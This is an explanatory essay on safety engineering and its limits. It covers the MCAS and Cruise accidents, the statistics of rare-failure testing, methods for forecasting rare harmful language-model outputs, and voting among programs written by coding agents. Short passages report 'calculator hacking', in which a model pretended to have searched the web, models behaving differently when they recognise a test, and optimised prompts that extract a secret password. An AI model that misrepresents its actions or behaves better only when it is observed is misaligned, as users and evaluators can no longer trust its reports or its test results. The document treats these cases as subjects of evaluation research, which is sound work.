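Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two classes below catastrophic. The ban on single failures that lead to catastrophe therefore did not prevent a design that depended on one sensor.

The classification rested on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately relieve the force on the controls, and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for its other models too.

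Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser directly instead of giving MCAS a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these distractions. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the manuals, so most airline pilots did not know it existed.

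Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond had some basis. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the same sensor fault, another crew disconnected the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. But they did this only after the software had activated several times, and after reconnecting the motor once to see whether the problem returned. The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

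The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. Boeing also limited how far it can move the stabiliser, so pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, with new training for pilots.

### Eight steps of safety engineering

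Bloomfield and Rushby summarise in eight steps how engineers make systems such as flight controls safe:

1. Describe the environment, including the weather, the sensors and their faults, and the people involved.
2. State the system's requirements, meaning the effects it should have on that environment.
3. Analyse hazards by looking for circumstances in which a system meeting those requirements could cause harm.
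4. Write safety requirements that constrain the system and set acceptable failure rates.
5. Validate the requirements by checking that they eliminate or reduce every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it satisfies the safety requirements.
8. Make an assurance case, a structured argument that all of this justifies using the system.

Engineers repeat the early steps because a remedy can create a new hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire in an aircraft's electronics bay. A fire-suppression system reduces that danger, but the engineers must then consider what happens if the system fails. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre likewise reduced the danger from stopping in traffic but introduced the danger of moving with somebody under the car.

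In these terms, Bloomfield and Rushby claim that every failure in modern aircraft traces to the validation in step 5 rather than to the verification in step 7. They regard hazard analysis, validation and the assurance case as the hardest steps, and they criticise the proposal for guaranteed safe AI for omitting them.

MCAS, which they call a typical but egregious example, largely supports their claim. The software did what Boeing specified. The mistakes were in the description of the environment, which represented pilots unrealistically, and in the hazard analysis, which underestimated the effects of a faulty sensor. The simulator trials meant to validate the assumptions left out the conditions that made those assumptions false.

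However, one detail of the Lion Air crash weakens the word "none". *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the final Indonesian report, which lists nine contributing factors. One was the lack of an alert telling the pilots that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing intended the alert to be standard on every MAX, but the display software showed it only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional indicator. That was a failure to implement a requirement, which belongs in step 7. It did not cause MCAS to activate, and nobody knows whether the alert would have saved the aircraft.

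The claim is also hard to refute because almost anything except a coding error can count as a failure of step 5. Bloomfield and Rushby allow that a failure of validation may involve any of the first four steps, as well as wider organisational failures.

The claim was about aircraft, and the Cruise collision shows that it is harder to apply to a system with learned components. The pull-over rule was a mistaken requirement, and Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults, which also suggests that the error lay in the earlier steps. But the map was wrong, and the collision detection subsystem reported a frontal impact as a side impact. Whether that misreport counts as failing verification depends on the subsystem's specification. The software would have violated a requirement to identify the correct side in every collision, but it may have met a requirement to do so only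 when the lidar had a clear view.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that steps 6 and 7 are hard for AI systems because learned components are opaque. They add that developers of general-purpose models cannot properly carry out steps 1 to 5 either, because they do not know what the models will be used for. Aviation's good record at step 7 therefore offers little reassurance to AI developers.

### Hazard analysis

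Analysts search for hazards in several ways. In a functional hazard assessment, they list what a system does, consider how each function could go wrong and classify the consequences. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they start from the parts and trace what happens if each one fails. To build a fault tree, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of events that could produce it.

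In a simple fault tree for MCAS, a crash requires both a false sensor reading and a crew that does not recover. If false readings trigger MCAS once in a million flight hours and crews fail to recover one time in a thousand, there is one crash per billion hours, which just meets the aviation limit. If crews fail to recover half the time, the crash rate is 500 times higher. The tree identifies the right combination of failures, but its result depends on a guess about how often crews fail to recover. The NTSB therefore asked for more robust ways to test such guesses.

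All these methods can miss accidents in which no part fails. System-theoretic process analysis, developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, is better suited to such accidents. The analyst lists the commands that a controller can give and looks for conditions in which it would be dangerous to give each one, to give it too early or too late, or not to give it at all. For a robotaxi, one command is "pull over after a collision", and one dangerous condition is that a person is under the car. The analyst can find that hazard without foreseeing details of the Cruise accident such as the hit-and-run driver or the mislabelled map.

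The analyst still has to take the hazard seriously. When Cruise staff first analysed the collision, they called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that a vehicle throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. Koopman wrote with hindsight, but drivers and emergency crews had long known that people can end up under cars.

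Hazard analysis is good at finding dangerous interactions between known parts and known surroundings, but it cannot show that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the process depends on human skill and experience, although software can check parts of the work.

### Unknown unsafe scenarios

ISO 21448, a car industry standard published in 2022, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for some situation, such as a sensor that cannot detect objects close to the bumper. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. The Cruise collision belongs mainly under ISO 21448. If MCAS were part of a car, the faulty sensor would fall under ISO 26262, even though the deeper mistake was about how pilots would respond.

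ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system is hazardous in them. When developers know a scenario is unsafe, they can improve the system, restrict its use or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to search for unknown unsafe scenarios with randomised simulations, long road tests and monitoring after release. Once they find one, they can address it in the same ways.

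This is useful because it makes developers plan for what they don't know. Simulation can find dangerous combinations that nobody wrote down, such as a low sun, a parked lorry and a cyclist, but it can combine only what its designers included. If simulated pedestrians vanish or stay upright after a collision, the simulation will never show one under the car, however many times it is run.

Road testing has no such restriction, but rare scenarios take too long to appear, and there may be a great many of them. If a thousand unsafe scenarios each occur once in 100 million miles, then on average one of them occurs every 100,000 miles.

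Earlier in 2023, another Cruise car had run into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise told the regulator that the software had predicted the bus's movement from its front section, which was no longer visible, and braked too late. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* describes such collisions as "exceptionally rare", citing more than a million driverless miles and extensive simulation. That may be true of collisions with articulated buses, but this evidence gave no assurance about the different rare event in October.

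### Restricting the operating conditions

Developers can avoid some unknown scenarios by limiting where and when a system operates. An automated vehicle's permitted conditions are called its operational design domain, which may exclude snow, motorways or speeds above 30 mph. This works well for dangers tied to a condition the developer can name. For example, keeping a car out of snow prevents failures caused by unknown weaknesses in how it drives in snow.

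Limiting the robotaxi to the conditions it was designed for would have done little in San Francisco, because it was already on an ordinary city street with a 25 mph limit, doing the job Cruise had built it for. Excluding every street with pedestrians would have prevented the collision but also ended the service. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, California limited the number of robotaxis Cruise could operate. That reduced how often the fleet would encounter an unsafe scenario, but didn't make any car safer in one.

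A restriction also depends on detecting when the system has left the permitted conditions. Boeing meant MCAS to act only at a high angle of attack, but MCAS took its angle reading from the sensor that had failed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend enforcing limits with separate guards that monitor a few simple external measurements. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, can monitor pressure, temperature and flow without a detailed model of the reactor core. Such a guard can detect a danger with an unknown cause if the danger affects those measurements. It is harder to find an equally simple measurement to confirm that nobody is under a car.

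### Limiting the damage

Designers can also limit how much harm a system does when its other protections fail. The MCAS redesign includes both approaches. Comparing the two sensors catches a fault that makes them disagree, but not one that gives both the same wrong reading. The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser helps in either case. It would also help against an undiscovered bug in MCAS, provided the limit itself works.

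Koopman suggests that after any crash that may have involved a pedestrian, a robotaxi should wait for a person to confirm that it is safe to move. If the Cruise car had waited, its remote staff would have had a chance to prevent the dragging, since the first video they received showed the collision. Instead, the dragging was well under way before they could have intervened. In a later crash in Santa Monica, which the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo vehicle hit a student, stopped in its lane and moved to the kerb after a remote worker directed it there. The student had walked away with minor injuries, so that crash does not show whether the worker would have noticed somebody trapped.

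Waiting can cause problems. San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking roads and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that these complaints led Cruise to favour pulling over quickly. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example on a railway crossing. But continuing can be dangerous for reasons the software does not recognise. *Crash scenarios involving supervised automation* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a vehicle that kept driving with debris stuck in a wheel well until the debris caught fire.

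These designs cannot show which scenario will cause trouble, and they need a less harmful state to fall back on. A car can usually stop, but an airliner must keep flying. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge developers to build such protections around AI components, using external monitors, fail-safe mechanisms and partitions that keep a fault in one part from spreading. They consider it intractable to make the AI itself trustworthy enough, though many AI researchers would disagree.

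Bloomfield and Rushby also want designers to plan for recovery after harm has occurred. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors notified the emergency services, although the remote staff had seen the collision. A bystander called them about two minutes later. By 3:45 the next morning, Cruise staff knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The company nevertheless kept its driverless fleet on the road, with the same software choosing when to pull over, until 26 October, two days after California suspended its permit.

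## Estimating one-in-a-million behaviour in language models

Cruise estimated how often its old software would cause a collision like the one in San Francisco, but only after that collision had happened. Developers of language models would like such estimates before release, even for behaviour that appears in one answer in a million. Waiting for such rare failures to appear in testing takes too long, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate their rates from far fewer tests.

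### What a clean test record can show

If a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If engineers see no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would have produced a failure more than 95% of the time. The largest *p* they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

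A filter that has screened ten million messages without a miss could still miss three in every ten million. To support a claim that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA argued that it would take too long to show by testing that aircraft software is reliable enough. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

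Engineers might instead try to extrapolate a program's reliability from its earlier bug fixes. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

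The required testing time falls if engineers can test a system much faster than it operates. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate drops to 1.3 years. Developers can also test many copies of a language model in parallel. But users send the most popular models billions of queries a day, so a test on the scale of deployment would cost about as much as deployment.

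Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after *t* failure-free hours the chance of the system surviving another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The system therefore has an even chance of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, its chance of surviving another billion hours is about one in a million.

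An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief, which needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered the track record of the developer's methods, but it provides little evidence. Even if a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, the expected chance of success with the eleventh is only 11/12. They found that combining several kinds of evidence helped, but not nearly enough.

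In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought this basic message still held. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry about whether they could trust the simulation and the program checking the answers. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on demonstrable reliability, since this depends on the system and the available evidence.

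Safety tests for language models typically use hundreds or thousands of queries. If 1,000 queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million queries. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that, below a certain rate of harm, no feasible number of independent trials makes a result of zero failures informative. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers can raise the rate enough to measure, but that is the rate of a different behaviour. Published results may not even allow a simple upper bound on the failure rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% could be rounded, and that without the number of trials nobody can work out which rates it rules out.

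### Forecasting the worst query

A test that records only "harmful" or "harmless" discards information. Two queries may both get harmless answers even though one would produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a trillion.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer, sampled at random from the model, shows a specified behaviour. They measure this probability for a small set of queries and use the results to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

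Earlier, in 2024, Wu and Hilton had estimated how often prompts drawn from an artificial distribution would make a model rank one particular token as the most likely to come next. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits them with formalising the problem of estimating low probabilities in language models. Jones and colleagues wanted forecasts for broader kinds of behaviour.

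In most of the experiments, the behaviour was writing one specific sentence containing dangerous information. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers could calculate the sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to write it. This makes a probability of one in a trillion as easy to measure as one in ten.

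They then convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

A higher score means a more dangerous query. For example, a probability of one in a million gives −2.63, one in 10,000 gives −2.22 and one half gives 0.37.

The reason for this odd-looking formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called Gumbel. If *S* is the fraction of queries scoring above *ψ*, then among the highest scores its logarithm falls approximately along a straight line:

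$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. To forecast the highest score among *n* queries, they find the score that one query in *n* should exceed. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

Suppose a developer tests about 1,000 queries, and the fitted line implies that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. These two points give *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5. For 100,000 queries, log *n* is 11.5, so the forecast score is −1.41, or an elicitation probability of 1.7%.

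| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Going from 100 queries to 1,000 raises the probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, which divides the exponent by 1.5. Each further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again, so the probability is 10⁻²·⁶⁷ at 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ at 100,000.

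If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, they would very probably not have seen the harmful sentence. But someone who found the worst of the 100,000 queries and sent it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting that sentence.

The forecast is sensitive to the points that determine the line. If the one-in-1,000 value were 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast based on ten scores depends partly on which queries happened to be in the evaluation set.

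### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate queries asking for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split the queries into small evaluation sets and larger sets representing deployment, and forecast the results for two Claude models and their base models, which had no safety training. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

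For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which they call the log-normal method. Its forecasts depend mostly on ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst query: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold: average error, in powers of ten | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
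| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries: average error, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, covers all the sizes of evaluation and deployment set. Only 72% of forecasts across all those sizes were within a factor of ten, rather than 86%, which partly explains why the average is so high. The other 28% must have been much worse. Even if every forecast in the 72% was off by a full factor of ten, the rest would have to be off by 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. So the method's forecasts are usually informative but sometimes badly wrong, and a developer with a single forecast can't easily tell which kind it is.

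Underestimates are more serious than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The straight line underestimated much less often than the log-normal method, but a third of its forecasts were still too low.

The specific sentence is also an imperfect proxy for harm, since a model can word the same instructions in many ways. A smaller experiment sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

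None of these experiments went beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, but forecasting the worst of a billion queries from 1,000 requires a millionfold increase. Extending the line in the worked example that far would put the worst query's elicitation probability at 45%, but the experiments give little reason to trust that estimate. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation also applies, because confirming that the line stays straight at that scale would require the tests that the developer hoped to avoid.

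### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. It was too low by a factor of about 60 in one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error.

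The forecast depends on two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight beyond the evaluation set. If the danger increases faster than the line, the forecast is too low. The second is that the evaluation set includes the kinds of query that turn out to be most dangerous in deployment.

This second assumption can fail even if both sets come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained no such prompts, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts did not predict the danger from the optimised ones.

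Their analysis may also explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The standard way of assigning positions to the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, even when the tail is perfectly straight. A developer should not treat this bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores and the shape of the tail, and a rare kind of dangerous query can easily make the forecast too low despite it.

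Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. Fine-tuning models so that their highest scores would lie closer to the line reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Such training could improve the score without making the model safer. In the password game, for instance, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. The researchers checked thousands of longer replies from one of the trained models and found no leaks. They have tried the method only on models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

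### Sampling from a more dangerous model

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling by measuring the probability of a fixed sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any harmful answer to a given query, however that answer is worded.

Checking only one answer per request can miss much of a model's harmful behaviour. In a first experiment, five safety-trained models received 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

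Another AI model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests, even if the tested model never misbehaved. The judge must have done better than that with Olmo, but anyone estimating a one-in-a-million behaviour needs either a judge that makes false alarms much less often than once in a million answers or people to check what it flags. Littlewood and Strigini's worry about the program that checks the answers also applies to the judge.

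Taking 10,000 samples for every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the altered model's, the estimate from *k* answers is

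$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one.

Suppose only one answer is harmful, and the original model gives it once in 10,000 attempts while the altered model gives it half the time. The researchers would most likely never see it in 500 samples from the original model, but would see it about 250 times in 500 samples from the altered one. Each occurrence is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's true rate.

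Angell and colleagues make the altered model using activation steering. They calculate the average difference between the original model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add that difference to the activity while the model writes. If they add too much, the altered model writes things that the original almost never would, and the estimate becomes erratic. They therefore blend the two models' predictions, or let the altered model write the opening and the original write the rest. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries.

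Importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per query while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for false statements and for flattering agreement with the user. The reduction in samples was greatest when the behaviour was rarest.

But this check covers only probabilities that ordinary sampling can measure. It left out queries that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, which made up 82% of the queries for Olmo. For one question put to the model Phi-4, importance sampling estimated the probability of a harmful answer at five in a trillion. Confirming by ordinary testing that the probability is no higher would take 600 billion harmless answers in a row.

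Importance sampling can also go wrong without warning if the altered model rarely produces some of the harmful answers that the original gives, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes. Suppose the original gives two harmful answers, each with probability one in 10,000, and the altered model gives the first half the time but the second only once in a million. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss the second answer, and the estimate will be about half the true value of 0.02%. If the second answer does appear, it gets a weight of 0.0001/0.000001 = 100, and the estimate jumps to about 20%. The method is correct on average over many runs, but a single run can be far off.

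In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using a second one. They periodically shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to become harmful. The method still needs a way to identify those answers.

### Whether test queries resemble real ones

Rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording.

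One suggested method is to measure the risk from many queries and use the results to predict the risk from unseen ones. In a test on reworded requests, measurements of 30% of them predicted the worst results among the other 70% well. However, the split was random, so most of the unseen requests were probably rewordings of ones already measured, whereas real users will also ask about new subjects.

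Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and say they did not study cases where they don't. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones. That is plausible for ordinary use of an established product over a short period. It is much less plausible for attackers, who learn from each reply and build on whatever works, so a forecast for 100,000 random queries does not apply to 100,000 attempts by an attacker.

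Schwarzer and Niekum found that the squared error of the forecast in their password game rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts came from the others. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different extremes. A developer who finds that test queries resemble real ones on average has therefore learned little about the worst one in a million.

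The best evidence from real use comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, removed the final reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five.

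One forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real product. Changes in what users asked had a smaller effect. Without the software differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

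This gives some support to the assumption that past queries resemble future ones, but the evidence comes from successive versions of one chatbot, within months of each other. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the topics, vocabulary and meaning of text shift systematically over time, and that models do best on text from periods close to their training data. Williams and colleagues warn that their results may not hold when a model gains a new ability, such as access to a new tool.

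Another advantage of real conversations is that they rarely look like tests. When asked to distinguish test conversations from real ones, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its elicitation probabilities in the test will be too low, and neither fitting a straight line nor importance sampling will correct them.

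### Behaviour nobody has defined

The behaviour must be specified before its elicitation probability can be calculated. Importance sampling also requires this, because it uses a judge to classify outputs as harmful and an altered model that produces more of them. A judge designed to detect dangerous chemical instructions would not have flagged any case of calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues address this by having an automated auditor read the simulated conversations and look for misbehaviour that is not yet on the list. When they applied it retrospectively to GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, the auditor found that behaviour, but this is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

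When auditors search for behaviour they haven't defined in advance, they face the same limit as in plain testing, because they don't know which answers to make more frequent or which scores to extrapolate. To have a 95% chance of seeing a new behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations, the threshold Williams and colleagues set for their audit, a developer would have needed to simulate about 100,000 conversations before releasing GPT-5.4. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would require about three million, and the auditor would still have to recognise the one or few examples as a problem.

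## Voting among programs written by different AI agents

Since testing cannot show that one program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers have tried combining several programs that are each only fairly reliable. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The system runs every version on each input and uses the answer that most of them give, so it can still be right when one version is wrong. Unlike identical copies, separately written versions can protect against bugs as well as hardware faults, if the teams make different mistakes.

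Writing a program several times is expensive, so engineers have done it only for a few critical systems. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two separately written programs, which disconnected if they disagreed for too long. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. AI coding agents can now write a complete program from a description, which makes extra versions cheap. The value of those versions depends on how often they fail on the same inputs.

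### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

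Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the 27 programs passed all of the million tests, and 23 of the 27 passed more than 99.9% of them.

However, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to the software-engineering blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The common faults the researchers first analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so the students had not copied from their neighbours. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic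 but not after rounding. Others had overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

This result mattered because supporters of N-version programming had assumed in their calculations that versions fail independently. Some had argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and even that hobbyists could supply versions by mail order. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might still help, but that it could be less reliable than those calculations predicted. They advised against using it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

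Some supporters attacked the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A later experiment, with better-trained programmers and a more stable specification, produced far fewer shared failures. But even an encouraging experiment cannot show that versions fail independently at the level of reliability aviation requires, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Confirming that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as confirming that one program almost never fails.

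### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write from a specification, and let *θ*(*x*) be the fraction of them that fail on input *x*. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

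$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the value if the programs failed independently. The second, the variance of *θ*, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for a real program.

Suppose one input in 1,000 is tricky, and 40% of programs fail on each tricky input while none fail on the others. A typical program then fails on 0.04% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in six million inputs, but they actually do so about once in 6,000.

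Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they tried some plausible patterns. In one, a single program failed on one input in 5,000. A vote among five programs was about 100 times more reliable, but it would have been more than 100,000 times more reliable if the programs had failed independently. Reducing the failure probability below one in a billion took 17 programs, instead of the five that would have been enough with independent failures.

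Voting can also do harm. If more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding programs to the vote makes the result more likely to be wrong on that input. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a vote among seven programs was better than a vote among any larger number.

### Repeating the experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models, each running in one of five agent systems, such as Claude Code or OpenAI Codex. They asked each model for a program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 combinations of model and language. The agents received the 1980s specification, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers.

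The researchers admitted 48 programs to the main experiment. In 12 of the other 21 attempts, the AI agent never produced the required program. Of the remaining nine programs, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
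| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 127 | about 115 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' programs, but Shape of Code warns against concluding that AI writes more reliable code than people, because human programmers in later experiments also made far fewer errors than the students. The specification has also been public since the 1980s, so the models' training data may have included it or solutions to it.

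The agents' programs did not fail independently either. The pooled figures understate the problem, because the worst program failed so often that its failures would have coincided with those of other programs many times by chance. Ron and colleagues found 419 shared failures among the Rust programs alone, where independence predicted about five, and also 419 among the Pascal programs, where it predicted about three.

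### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Failures fell on average from 387 per million for one program to 131 per million for a group. They call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of three, much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. For independent programs that each fail with probability *p*, the voting formula gives a group of three a failure probability of about 3*p*². With 387 failures per million, that is 3 × 0.000387², or 0.45 failures per million, an improvement of about 860 times.

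The published totals suggest that the reason is a fault shared by 18 of the 48 programs, which makes them fail on the same 419 inputs. If the 5,406 groups containing at least two of those 18 programs each failed 419 times and no other group failed, the average would be 130.96 failures per million. The measured average was 130.99.

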